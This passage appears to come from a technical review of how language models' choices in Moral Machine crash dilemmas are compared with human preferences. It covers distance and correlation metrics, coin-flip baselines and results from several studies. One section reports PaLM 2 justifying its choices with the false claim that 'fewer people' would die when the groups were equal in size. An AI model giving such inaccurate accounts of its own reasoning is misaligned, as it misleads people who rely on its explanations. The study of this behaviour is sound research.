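| Correlation | Six sparing rates | 1 | undefined |

A coin flipper has an AMCE of zero on every factor, so its distance from humans depends only on the published human scores. The squares of the nine world-average scores, using 0.35 for law, add up to 1.24, so the distance is the square root of that, 1.11. For the six factors in MIS, the distance is 1.05, or 0.52 on the scale of sparing rates.

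The same figure therefore means different things in different studies. A Euclidean distance of 0.6 over nine AMCEs corresponds to a typical gap of 0.2 per factor, or 10 percentage points in the sparing rate, while an MIS of 0.6 corresponds to about 24.5 points. Jin and colleagues give the maximum MIS as √6, or about 2.45, which is misleading because a model could reach it only if people were unanimous on every factor. A model that always took the minority's side would score 1.71 against the actual human averages.

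### Why a coin flipper does so well

Each invented model below uses one sparing rate for all six factors in MIS. The human rates are 0.80 for species and number, 0.745 for age, 0.65 for status, 0.60 for fitness and 0.55 for gender.

| Model | Sparing rate on every factor | MIS |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the majority's side | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Usually takes the majority's side | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.52 |
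| Leans slightly to the minority's side | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Always takes the minority's side | 0.00 | 1.71 |

The first model's answers match most people's preferences on all six factors. The fourth model's answers go against them on all six, slightly favouring pets, smaller groups and the elderly, yet it scores better than the first. The first two models' answers favour the same groups and differ only in how consistently they do so.

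The nine-factor distance has the same problem. A model that decides only by the characters, and always for the side most people favour, has an AMCE of 1 on the six character factors and 0 on the three situational ones. Its distance from humans is 1.63, compared with 1.11 for a coin flip.

The penalty for all-or-nothing answers is largest where people are nearly indifferent. The first model's penalty is 0.20 on species for always saving the human over the pet, but 0.45 on gender for always saving the woman. This may explain why, across the models Jin and colleagues tested, MIS correlated most strongly with a model's preference on gender (0.87, compared with 0.69 for age and 0.68 for fitness). They attribute GPT-4o Mini's score, the worst of the 19, mainly to all-or-nothing answers, such as always saving humans over animals.

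Whether such a model deserves a poor score depends on what it is supposed to imitate. If the aim is to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, a model that never saves the elderly group misses the quarter of human choices that saved them. But the human rates are averages over millions of people. A single visitor who always saved the larger group, the younger group and so on would also score 0.79, and few would call that person misaligned with humanity.

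A little geometry shows why weak preferences score well. Treat the AMCEs of the model and of humans as two arrows with lengths *m* and *h*, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The squared distance between their tips is

*m*² + *h*² − 2*mhc*.

For a given direction, the distance is smallest when *m* = *c* × *h*. A model whose direction is slightly off, with a cosine of 0.8, is closest to people when its preferences are 80 percent as strong as theirs. If the cosine is zero or negative, the model is closest when it has no preferences.

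### The effect in published results

Vida and colleagues found three models whose choices showed no significant preference in any language. These models have lower errors than GPT-3.5:

| | RMSE | MAB |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| MPT 30B, Falcon 7B and MPT 7B (no preferences) | 0.32 to 0.34 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B | 0.37 to 0.39 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.26 |

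Of the four models with measurable preferences, only Gemini came closer to the human scores than the three models without any. Vida and colleagues warn that the low errors of those three do not indicate human-like values, and attribute the low errors to the human scores being "roughly uniformly distributed". But the size of the human scores matters more than their distribution. When a model's AMCEs are all zero, its RMSE is the root mean square of the human scores, which is low because most of those scores are small.

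A score near the coin-flip baseline may mean that the model ignored the scenario. The three models ran at temperature zero, so they did not choose at random. But a model that always typed "1" would also score near the baseline, because the outcomes came in random order and each kind of group would survive about half the time.

Their errors are also a little below the 0.37 expected from the rounded human scores, probably because they used a slightly different human vector. Vida and colleagues report a human MAB of 0.270, whereas the rounded scores average 0.31. A baseline is valid only for the human vector used to compute it, so each study needs its own baseline.

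Llama 3 70B shows why MAB is useful alongside RMSE. Its preferences are about as strong as people's (0.26 against 0.27), yet it has the largest error. A model that reversed every human preference but held it with the same strength would have twice the error of a coin flipper, or about 0.65, which is close to Llama's 0.67. Such a result is a reason to check whether the model misread the answer labels.

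The coin-flip baseline also affects how to interpret other results. In the study by Ahmad and Takemoto, distances range from 0.6 to 2.0, and the median for open-source models is 1.2, so about half of those models did no better than a coin flip. Jin and colleagues report that only three of their 19 models score below 0.6, but the coin flipper also scores below that threshold, at 0.52. That comparison is approximate because their overall score averages results across many languages, weighted by the number of speakers.

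### Making a model less certain

Dao-Sy and colleagues propose DISCA, a method that uses several persona prompts to steer a model towards a country's values. They tested directly how much of its benefit came from simply making the model less extreme.

They divided the gap between the unmodified model's scores for the two answers by a number *T* before turning it into a probability. Without this division, a gap of 4 gives the model a 98 percent probability of saving the favoured group. With *T* = 8, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. The model still favours the same group in every scenario, so its moral judgement has not changed in any interesting sense.

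The table gives the average MIS over 20 countries, with lower scores closer to people:

| Model | Unmodified | With *T* = 8 | With DISCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.849 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| Magistral Small | 0.403 | 0.363 | 0.350 |
| Phi-4 | 0.454 | 0.381 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.575 | 0.426 | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.359 | 0.362 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.638 | 0.520 | 0.571 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.495 | 0.425 | 0.478 |

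Dividing by 8 improved the scores of all seven models and beat DISCA on four of them. Magistral did best at *T* = 3, where its score of 0.348 is also slightly better than DISCA's. The other six did best at 8, the largest value tested, so weakening the preferences further might have improved their scores.

Dao-Sy and colleagues conclude that MIS "rewards decisions that are less extreme" and that part of DISCA's gain can be achieved without any information about a country. They don't offer the division as a rival method, because choosing the best *T* requires the human scores that the model is supposed to match. They recommend that future studies include a similar control, with *T* chosen without those scores.

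As *T* grows, every model approaches the coin flipper, which would have an MIS of around 0.52 if the 20 countries resemble the world average. Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-3.5-mini are still above this with DISCA, so much of their improvement may come from weakening strong wrong preferences.

### What correlation adds

The correlation ignores the overall strength of the preferences, so it can reveal when a model's errors shrink without its pattern of strong and weak preferences becoming more like the human one. With DISCA, Llama-3.3-70B's MIS fell by 21 percent, but its average correlation with the human vectors went from 0.00 to −0.01.

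Most of the error came from the score for sparing the larger group. On average, the unmodified model spared the larger group 59 percentage points less often than humans did. No human rate exceeds 100 percent, so the model must have saved the larger group in at most 41 percent of cases on average. DISCA reduced the gap to 45 points, which still accounts for nearly half of the remaining squared error. When Dao-Sy and colleagues replaced this score with the human value, the average correlation rose to 0.40, and the correlation became positive in all eight countries where it had been negative.

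Correlation can also improve with little change in distance. With DISCA, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46, while its MIS barely moved, from 0.495 to 0.478. Phi-4 improved on both measures, with its correlation rising from 0.08 to 0.56. Qwen3-VL-8B's distance fell by 19 percent, but its correlation also fell, from 0.28 to 0.22.

Correlation also has serious weaknesses. It ignores a constant shift, so subtracting 0.35 from each of the six human sparing rates gives new rates that have a correlation of exactly 1 with the originals. Yet a model with those new rates would prefer pets, smaller groups, the elderly, people of lower status, the less fit and men. The correlation also uses only six points, so for a single comparison it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

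The correlation even depends on how the researcher labels the factors. Scoring gender as a preference for men instead of women, for both the model and humans, changes the correlation but not the distance. This matters in practice because the human vector in Takemoto's public code has reversed signs for three factors.

The cosine from the geometric argument avoids both the shift problem and the labelling problem. It is the sum of the products of the model's and the human AMCEs, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the shifted model it is −0.52, which correctly indicates disagreement. For the model that always takes the majority's side it is 0.89, whereas the Pearson correlation is undefined because all six of the model's scores are equal.

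### What to report together

The most useful result a study can publish is the full preference vector for each model and language, along with the scale and what a positive score means. Readers can then compute every other measure from these vectors and see whether a large distance comes from one reversed preference or several exaggerated ones.

Any distance needs two reference points computed from the same human vector: the distance for a model that flips a coin and the distance for one that always takes the majority's side. Dividing by the coin-flip distance also makes studies easier to compare. On that scale, Ahmad and Takemoto's best result is 0.6/1.11 = 0.54, whereas an MIS of 0.6 is 0.6/0.52 = 1.15, which is worse than chance. The comparison is still rough because the two distances cover different factors.

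Direction and strength should be reported separately. Direction can be measured by the cosine and the number of factors on which the model agrees with the majority, and strength by comparing the model's MAB with the human MAB. A model with a high cosine and a MAB twice the human value has recognisably human preferences but applies them too rigidly, while one with a low cosine and a MAB near zero may not have engaged with the scenarios at all.

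A study of several languages also has to state whether it averages the model's rates before computing the distance from human preferences, or computes a distance for each language and then averages those. Suppose people save humans over pets in 80 percent of cases, and a model does so in 90 percent in one language and 70 percent in another. Averaging the rates first gives 80 percent and a distance of zero. Computing the distance in each language first gives an average distance of 0.10. The second method is the right one for judging a model language by language, because it prevents errors in different languages from canceling out.

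A distance needs a margin of error, because random noise pushes it up on average. With 310 scenarios divided over six factors, as in the tests of Dao-Sy and colleagues, actual coin flips would score about 0.55 instead of 0.52. Resampling the scenarios many times and recomputing the distance shows how much it could vary by chance, but not how much it depends on the set-up. Dao-Sy and colleagues have two sets of results for an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B on the same scenarios, one from a separate run and one recorded together with the persona prompts. The average MIS was 0.468 in the first set and 0.403 in the second. DISCA was better than the unmodified model in 18 of 20 countries when compared with the first set, but in only 10 when compared with the second.

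## Comparing models with the world average

Three studies from the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan supply most of the evidence on how close language models come to the world average. All three use the same English prompt, the same nine factors and the 2018 human scores, so their results are easy to compare. None of them shows how much the results depend on that prompt. This matters because *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

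Like people, most of the larger models save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but many make these choices much more consistently than people do. Larger models tend to match the human scores more closely, but the improvement with size is gradual, and many small models match them less well than random choices would.

### Four models from 2023

Takemoto put up to 50,000 scenarios each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

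| Model | Three strongest preferences | Where it departs from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Larger groups, humans, females | Slightly favours large over fit characters |
| GPT-4 | Humans, larger groups, lawful pedestrians | Slightly favours large over fit characters |
| PaLM 2 | Pedestrians, humans, females | Slightly favours smaller groups, lower status and large characters |
| Llama 2 7B | Larger groups, higher status, passengers | Nearly neutral between humans and pets; slightly favours males and unlawful pedestrians |

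The two GPT models were closest to the human average, and PaLM 2 was furthest from it. Llama 2's scores are the least certain of the four because it refused so often.

When a model favoured the same side as people, its preference was often much stronger. People save pedestrians over passengers, and females over males, in only about 55 percent of cases. Every model except Llama 2 had a clearly stronger preference on both factors, and GPT-4 also had stronger preferences than people on species, number and law. The chart in Takemoto's journal version probably understates the gap for number, because it compares each model's average effect with the human effect for groups with four extra members.

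Takemoto suggests two possible causes for these exaggerated preferences. Training may reward models for confident predictions, or models may have learned an exaggerated version of Western preferences from Western texts. The study provides no direct evidence for either. Western texts could explain the emphasis on saving more lives, which tends to be stronger in more individualistic countries, but they don't explain the preference for pedestrians well, since the three cultural clusters hardly differ on it.

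Takemoto also asked PaLM 2 to explain its unusual choices. To exclude other factors, the test used only scenarios in which both groups were pedestrians, there were no signals and the car went straight ahead. When PaLM 2 saved the smaller group, its explanations often included the false claim that "fewer people" would die. The same claim was also common when it saved large characters over athletes, although those groups were equal in size.

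Poor counting is a less plausible explanation when the choice has nothing to do with number. The phrase looks more like a stock justification, which fits Takemoto's suggestion that PaLM 2 overgeneralised from its training data. Takemoto gives examples of these answers but doesn't say how often the model used the phrase.

### Fifty-two models and their updates

Ahmad and Takemoto extended the comparison to 52 models, including successive versions of the same model. Choosing at random would score about 1.11 on the scale below.

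| Models | Distance from humans |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9 to 1.0 (o1-mini 0.7) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, 70B | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Smaller Llama models, 1B to 8B | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Mistral-NeMo, Command R+ | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Vicuna, Phi-3.5 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
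| Gemma, 2B to 27B | 1.1 to 2.0 |

A long distance can come from exaggerating human preferences or from reversing them. The rounded scores that Ahmad and Takemoto single out are enough to tell the two apart for GPT-4 and for a group of Claude models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku). A dash means that they single out no score for that factor.

| Factor | People | GPT-4 | Squared gap | Claude group | Squared gap |
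|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Number | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Law | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Status | 0.3 | – | – | −0.3 | 0.36 |
| Fitness | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.09 | −0.5 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Pedestrians | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | −0.4 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.58 | | 1.55 |

The square roots of the totals are 0.76 and 1.24, close to the published distances, so the missing factors cannot matter much. Exaggeration accounts for about 85 percent of GPT-4's total. In the Claude group, about 70 percent of the total comes from three reversed preferences: for large characters, for people of lower status and for passengers. Making GPT-4 less certain would close much of its gap, but making the Claude models less certain would not undo their reversals.

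The reversal on fitness is the most widespread. GPT-4o also favoured large characters slightly (−0.1), and the Gemini models did so more clearly (−0.3). Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models may have learned a principle of protecting the vulnerable and apply it too rigidly. This matches the scores for fitness and status, but it matches the Claude group's preference for passengers less well, because pedestrians are more vulnerable without a car around them.

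Newer versions of a model were sometimes further from the world average than older ones. The distance for Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then 2.0 over three versions. Among Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it fell from 1.1 to 0.8 between Llama 2 and Llama 3, then doubled to 1.6 with Llama 3.1. GPT-4o was further from the average than GPT-4. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku's rose.

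Some updates changed a model's choices far more than its distance from the world average. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.7 on the passenger factor, meaning they saved the passengers in about 85 percent of cases. A later version scored 0.7 and saved the pedestrians about as often. Yet the gap from the human score of 0.1 shrank only from 0.8 to 0.6. Anyone who tracks a model over time should therefore compare its preference vectors as well as its distances.

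Commercial models were closer to people than open models were, with a median distance of 0.9 versus 1.2. The difference disappeared when Ahmad and Takemoto compared the commercial models only with open models above 10 billion parameters, whose median was also 0.9 (p = 0.92). This suggests that size matters more than whether a model is open or commercial, but the test included too few large open models to show that the two groups are equal. There were only about nine, and three of them were Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

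Across the open models, size and distance had a rank correlation of −0.54, so larger models tended to be closer to people. There were many exceptions, such as Llama 3.2, which had a distance of 1.2 with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 with 3 billion. The smaller model's distance is near the coin-flip baseline, so it may be closer to people because its preferences are weaker.

### A scaling law for distance

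In January 2026, Takemoto studied model size again, using 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, so a model that can reason in writing before it answers may count twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Standard configurations judged 10,000 scenarios and reasoning configurations judged 5,000.

The distance *D* fell as model size *S* grew, following the power law *D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10). A model ten times as large has a distance about 21 percent shorter, since 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large, since 2^(1/0.10) = 1,024.

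Takemoto's statistical tables can also be used to predict *D* from a language model's size. The simplest statistical model that allows for differences between language model families gives *D* = 1.39 × *S*^(−0.096), where *S* is the number of parameters in billions. A fuller version adds the effect of reasoning, which depends on size.

| Parameters | Predicted distance | Estimated effect of reasoning on distance |
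|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | −30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | −20% |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | −9% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | +4% |

The predicted distance from people's answers falls to the coin-flip baseline at about 10 billion parameters. Below that size, the typical model is further from people than random answers would be, so much of the improvement among small models consists of getting up to chance level. Some of their bad answers probably come from misreading the question. In the 2025 study, the two smallest Llama 3.2 models slightly favoured pets over humans, which is easier to explain as confusion than as a moral view.

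The law also predicts the distance of any single model only roughly. Its R² is 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. A typical model's distance is about 25 percent above or 20 percent below the prediction, a deviation as large as the effect of a tenfold difference in size. Takemoto notes that the scatter looks narrower among large models, which would make the prediction more reliable for them.

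The data also do not establish that the relationship is a power law. Takemoto prefers the power law partly because its R² is higher than the 0.47 of a logarithmic curve. But the power law was fitted to the logarithm of the distance and the logarithmic curve to the distance itself, so the two R² values measure different things. Both curves describe a slow improvement with size, and they would differ mainly in their predictions for models outside the tested range.

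The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates from published literature, because their makers do not disclose them. Even so, random errors in the estimates would tend to hide a relationship with size, and the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, whose sizes are public, mostly show the same trend.

It is harder to tell whether size itself causes the improvement. Larger models are usually also trained with more computing power and more care, and they may have learned the Moral Machine's published results. Takemoto argues that a model cannot have memorised so many scenarios, but memorising the main findings, such as the preference for the young, would be enough to move its answers towards the human scores.

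After controlling for model size, Takemoto found no significant effect of release date (p = 0.76). This is weak evidence about progress over time, because 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, but it agrees with the earlier finding that updates often fail to bring a model closer to human preferences.

Reasoning models were closer to people on average, but mainly among small models (p = 0.024 for the difference by size). The percentages in the table are estimates with wide margins of error, so the slight increase at 1,000 billion parameters may well be noise. These data give no reason to expect reasoning to make a model of that size choose more like people do.

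### The reasons models give

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) studies what models write about such choices. A consequentialist reason appeals to results, such as the number of lives saved. A deontological reason appeals to a duty, rule or right, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

The team wrote 640 English dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, varying the characters' age, gender, status and fitness and the size of the groups. The model reasoned step by step before choosing in one condition, and chose first and explained afterwards in the other. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, eight for each theory.

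The balance of reasons in the next table is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The last row covers only dilemmas with groups of different sizes. It gives the extra lives the models saved as a share of the extra lives they could have saved. Choosing at random would score 0.5.

| | Chooses, then explains | Reasons, then chooses |
|---|---|---|
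| Balance of reasons, all dilemmas | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Age | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Fitness | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Status | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Gender | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Share of extra lives saved | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Models gave more consequentialist reasons when explaining a choice they had already made than when reasoning before one. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a choice as mainly deontological, but their average of 0.05 is slightly consequentialist, at roughly 53 percent to 47. That imbalance is too small to mean much, given the errors in Gemini's labeling of the reasons. In a sample the team checked by hand, about 15 percent of the labels Gemini assigned were wrong, and it missed about 14 percent of the correct ones. The difference between reasoning before and after a choice is larger and more convincing.

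Every model also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size, which is unsurprising, since only then can a choice save more people. The contrast was sharper in more capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test. They appealed more to outcomes when the group sizes differed and more to duties and fairness when the sizes were equal, so a single label such as "utilitarian" would misdescribe them.

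Models that reasoned before choosing also saved the larger group more often. Across models, reasons written before the choice were better predictors of how many lives a model saved than reasons written afterwards. This supports the suspicion that an explanation requested after a choice, like PaLM 2's, may have little to do with how the model made it. Reasoning written beforehand is better evidence, but Samway and colleagues caution that it may not show the real process either.

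They also compared six models trained to reason with similar models that had only been told to think step by step. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.87 on extra lives, up from 0.58 for the ordinary model, and its 70B counterpart scored 0.99, up from 0.74. Qwen 3 32B rose from 0.95 to 1.00.

People save the larger group in about 80 percent of cases. Only the smallest of the six pairs moved closer to that figure, because the other reasoning models overshot it. The comparison is approximate, since these dilemmas sometimes set five criminals against one doctor, whereas the Moral Machine's scenarios about number add characters to otherwise identical groups. Still, it suggests that Takemoto found reasoning helped mostly small models because reasoning strengthens a preference that is too weak in small models and already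 too strong in many large ones.

Training may also contribute to the exaggeration. Samway and colleagues tested four models before and after a training stage that uses comparisons between better and worse answers. All four saved the larger group more often afterwards. Tülu 3 70B, for example, rose from 0.80 to 0.88. Four models are too few to settle whether training is a cause, but this is more direct evidence than Takemoto had in 2023.

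### Passengers against pedestrians

*Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice between passengers and pedestrians in more detail. It varied the size of each group, its share of young people, its share of females and its risk of dying, each over three levels, as well as whether the pedestrians were jaywalking. It tested five models on all 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 combinations.

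GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large saved the pedestrians in all 13,122 scenarios. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo almost always did too. Only GPT-4's choices varied enough for statistical analysis.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to minimise overall harm. The design makes it possible to test this, because multiplying the number of people in each group by their risk of dying gives the expected deaths. In 3,078 of the scenarios, or 23 percent, saving the pedestrians would lead to more expected deaths than saving the passengers. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large never saved the passengers in these scenarios, although a model that minimised expected deaths always would.

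The result may not show a preference for pedestrians. "Case 1" always meant swerving into a barrier and saving the pedestrians, so a model that always picked the first option, or always preferred to swerve, would give the same answers. GPT-4o mini's result is suspicious because it was the only GPT-4o model without an extreme preference for pedestrians in Ahmad and Takemoto's tests, which did not tie the pedestrians to one option. Xu and colleagues also revised their prompt over several rounds until the answers were stable, which may have favoured a wording that produces uniform answers.

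For GPT-4, the team estimated how each feature changed the odds of saving the passengers. Passengers who were all aged 5 to 29 had about nine times the odds of being saved as a group with no one that age (e^2.19 ≈ 9), and an all-female group had about three times the odds of an all-male one. A higher risk of death for the passengers also raised their odds of being saved. The number of pedestrians had no significant effect on its own, but the expected number of pedestrian deaths did.

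These effects could outweigh GPT-4's strong preference for saving pedestrians. The published coefficients imply that with every feature at its middle value, GPT-4 would save the passengers less than 1 percent of the time, whether or not the pedestrians were jaywalking. With six young female passengers at 60 percent risk and two older male pedestrians at 40 percent, it would save the passengers about 65 or 96 percent of the time, depending on whether the pedestrians were jaywalking.

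The study is unclear about which figure belongs to the jaywalkers. Xu and colleagues describe the higher value of this variable as "law-abiding", which would mean that GPT-4 was much more willing to kill pedestrians who obeyed the law. But they also write that GPT-4 tends to blame jaywalkers, and GPT-4 favoured lawful pedestrians in both Kyushu studies that tested it. The label is therefore probably reversed.

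### Models released in 2026

The newest published comparison with the world average still appears to be Takemoto's from January 2026, so the evidence covers mainly models from 2024 and 2025. Later papers do not necessarily test newer models. In June 2026, Ng and Kasneci presented a study of GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite that turned three of the Moral Machine's factors into choices about whom a robot should help first. The models often helped the larger group first so consistently that their exaggerated preference for saving more people does not seem to depend on the scenario involving cars or deaths.

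*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered 100 moral scenarios, including 15 trolley problems, with its reasoning mode on and off. The test has no human baseline and yields no AMCEs, so it cannot show whether these models judge more like people than their predecessors did.

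Reasoning seldom changed a verdict. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts in 1 scenario in 100, GPT-5.5 in 6, DeepSeek in 8 and Qwen in 9. This fits Takemoto's finding that reasoning matters less in large models. But the average length of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable only because it hardly used reasoning mode.

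Madur also found that reasoning brought the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. On average, 6.7 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed on these scenarios, up from 5.4. Some increase was likely anyway, because Madur selected these scenarios on the basis that the models disagreed in the first run. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement between the models barely changed.

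Models from different companies still seem to differ in their moral outlook. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 percent of requests that would break a deontological principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. The benchmark measures which requests a model will carry out, not whom it would save in a crash. Takemoto's code and human scores are public, so anyone with access to the 2026 models can run the nine-factor comparison on them.

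## Comparing ten languages with three cultural clusters

A study in English alone cannshow whether a model judges differently in Arabic or Korean. Vida and colleagues therefore put the same 6,500 scenarios to language models in all ten languages of the Moral Machine site. They found that the models have moral preferences, that these preferences change with the prompt language, and that they do not match those of the people who speak it. The last finding is the least secure, partly because of how they matched languages with people and partly because the results for one model, Llama 3 70B, may be reversed.

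The study tested 12 models, leaving out GPT-4 because it was too expensive and PaLM 2 because Google had already retired it. Five of the 12 gave almost no usable answers and three had no measurable preferences, so the findings about language come from the remaining four: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.

### One vote per country

Vida and colleagues assigned each language to one of the three cultural clusters. They used a software package to list the countries and territories where the language is official, looked up each place's cluster in the human data, and chose the cluster that contained the most of these places.

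| Language | Western places | Eastern places | Southern places | Assigned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 4 | 5 | Western |
| French | 7 | 1 | 6 | Western |
| German | 5 | 0 | 0 | Western |
| Portuguese | 3 | 1 | 0 | Western |
| Russian | 5 | 1 | 0 | Western |
| Arabic | 5 | 8 | 2 | Eastern |
| Chinese | 1 | 4 | 0 | Eastern |
| Japanese | 0 | 1 | 0 | Eastern |
| Korean | 0 | 1 | 0 | Eastern |
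| Spanish | 3 | 0 | 17 | Southern |

The rule is simple and easy to repeat, but it gives Monaco the same weight as France. French counts as Western by seven places to six, although France is in the Southern cluster. Without Monaco and Jersey, French would be Southern. The package also wrongly lists Spanish as an official language of Guam, where the official languages are English and Chamorro, but this doesn't change the result for Spanish.

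Portuguese and Russian are grouped with the Western languages because the clusters are based on people's answers, not geography, and the answers from Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Russia all fall in the Western cluster. A problem with this comparison is that a cluster average doesn't describe any particular country. A model that matched Brazilians perfectly in Portuguese would still show an error when compared with the average Western preferences.

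Spanish is the only language in the Southern cluster, so an odd translation of a single Spanish word could look like a feature of Southern culture. Spanish also counts as much as the five Western languages together in each model's published total error, which is the square root of the average squared error over the three clusters. Vida and colleagues acknowledge that the Southern cluster contains one language and that such broad groups may hide differences between cultures.

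### What the four models preferred

Vida and colleagues compared each model's scores with the human scores in each cluster. The errors below are root mean squared errors, so a lower number means the model's scores were closer to the human scores.

| Model | Main preferences | Western error | Eastern error | Southern error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Lawful pedestrians, humans | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
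| GPT-3.5 | Lawful pedestrians, smaller groups | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | Smaller groups | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | Smaller groups, pets, lower status, passengers | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Three models without preferences | None | 0.32 to 0.34 | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.34 |

All four models slightly favoured men over women and passengers over pedestrians, the reverse of what people preferred. None showed a preference between swerving and staying on course, and only Llama 3 8B seemed to take age or fitness into account. Vida and colleagues suggest, with no evidence beyond the scores, that people may see a crash as their own fault and sacrifice themselves, whereas an autonomous car is at fault either way and so protects its passengers.

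The prompt language affected some of these preferences. GPT-3.5's preference for smaller groups was weaker in the Eastern languages, and its preference for lawful pedestrians was strongest in Spanish. Llama 3 70B's preferences were also weaker in the Eastern languages, where the average size of its scores was 0.20, compared with 0.28 in the Western languages and 0.30 in Spanish.

All four models had their smallest error in the Eastern cluster, but this does not mean that they had learned the most about Eastern cultures. When a model's preferences point the wrong way, weakening them brings its answers closer to people's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B had almost no measurable preferences in the Eastern languages, and their errors there are about what a model without preferences would get. Only Gemini's error was clearly smaller than that.

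### Reading the relative scores

To compare the clusters, Vida and colleagues also report each model's results as z-scores. For each factor, a z-score measures how many standard deviations the model's AMCE in one cluster is above or below the model's own average. The human study used the same kind of score to compare its clusters.

Suppose a model's AMCE for sparing humans over pets is −0.5 in the Western cluster, −0.6 in the Eastern one and −0.7 in the Southern one. The average is −0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.08, so the z-scores are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The model saves the pets in 75 percent of its Western scenarios. Its Western z-score is positive because its preference for pets is a little weaker there than in the other clusters, not because it prefers humans.

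A z-score also doesn't show how large a difference is. A model with AMCEs of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 would have the same three z-scores as the model above, even though its choices barely depend on species or language. Readers therefore need the original AMCEs and their margins of error next to the z-scores. In this study, the margins were widest for gender, where the models showed no clear difference between clusters.

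Vida and colleagues write that a model "prefers" something in a cluster when they mean that it prefers it more there than in the other clusters. They warn readers about this shorthand, which is easy to misread. For example, they describe Gemini as favouring pets in the Western cluster because its preference for humans was weakest there, although it favoured humans in all three clusters.

Relative scores are still the right way to test whether a model follows cultural differences, because a model can be too extreme in every language and still vary between languages as people do between countries. Age and status are the best factors to check, because people in the Eastern cluster have clearly weaker preferences on both. Both Llama 3 models did the opposite, favouring the young and people of higher status more in the Eastern languages than in the others. Gemini varied in the same direction as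 people on both factors, but its margin of error for age was wide.

### Sorting the languages into groups

A second test groups languages by how similarly a model treats them, without using the assigned clusters. Vida and colleagues started with each language as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups that, once combined, least increased the spread of scores within groups. If a model had learned the cultural differences behind the languages, the resulting tree should resemble the human one. No model reproduced the three human clusters.

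The small number of languages weakens this test. The human tree covers 130 countries and the models' trees cover at most ten languages, so Vida and colleagues say the trees cannot be compared directly. Spanish is the only language in the South group, and one language cannot form a cluster, so the best possible result for the South would be a separate branch for Spanish.

The method also produces a tree from any set of numbers, including noise. The trees for Gemini, Llama 3 70B and MPT 30B came closest to the human clusters, but MPT 30B had no measurable preferences, so its partial resemblance was probably due to chance. The same may be true of the other two. A researcher can check this by resampling the scenarios, rebuilding the tree many times and counting how often each branch reappears.

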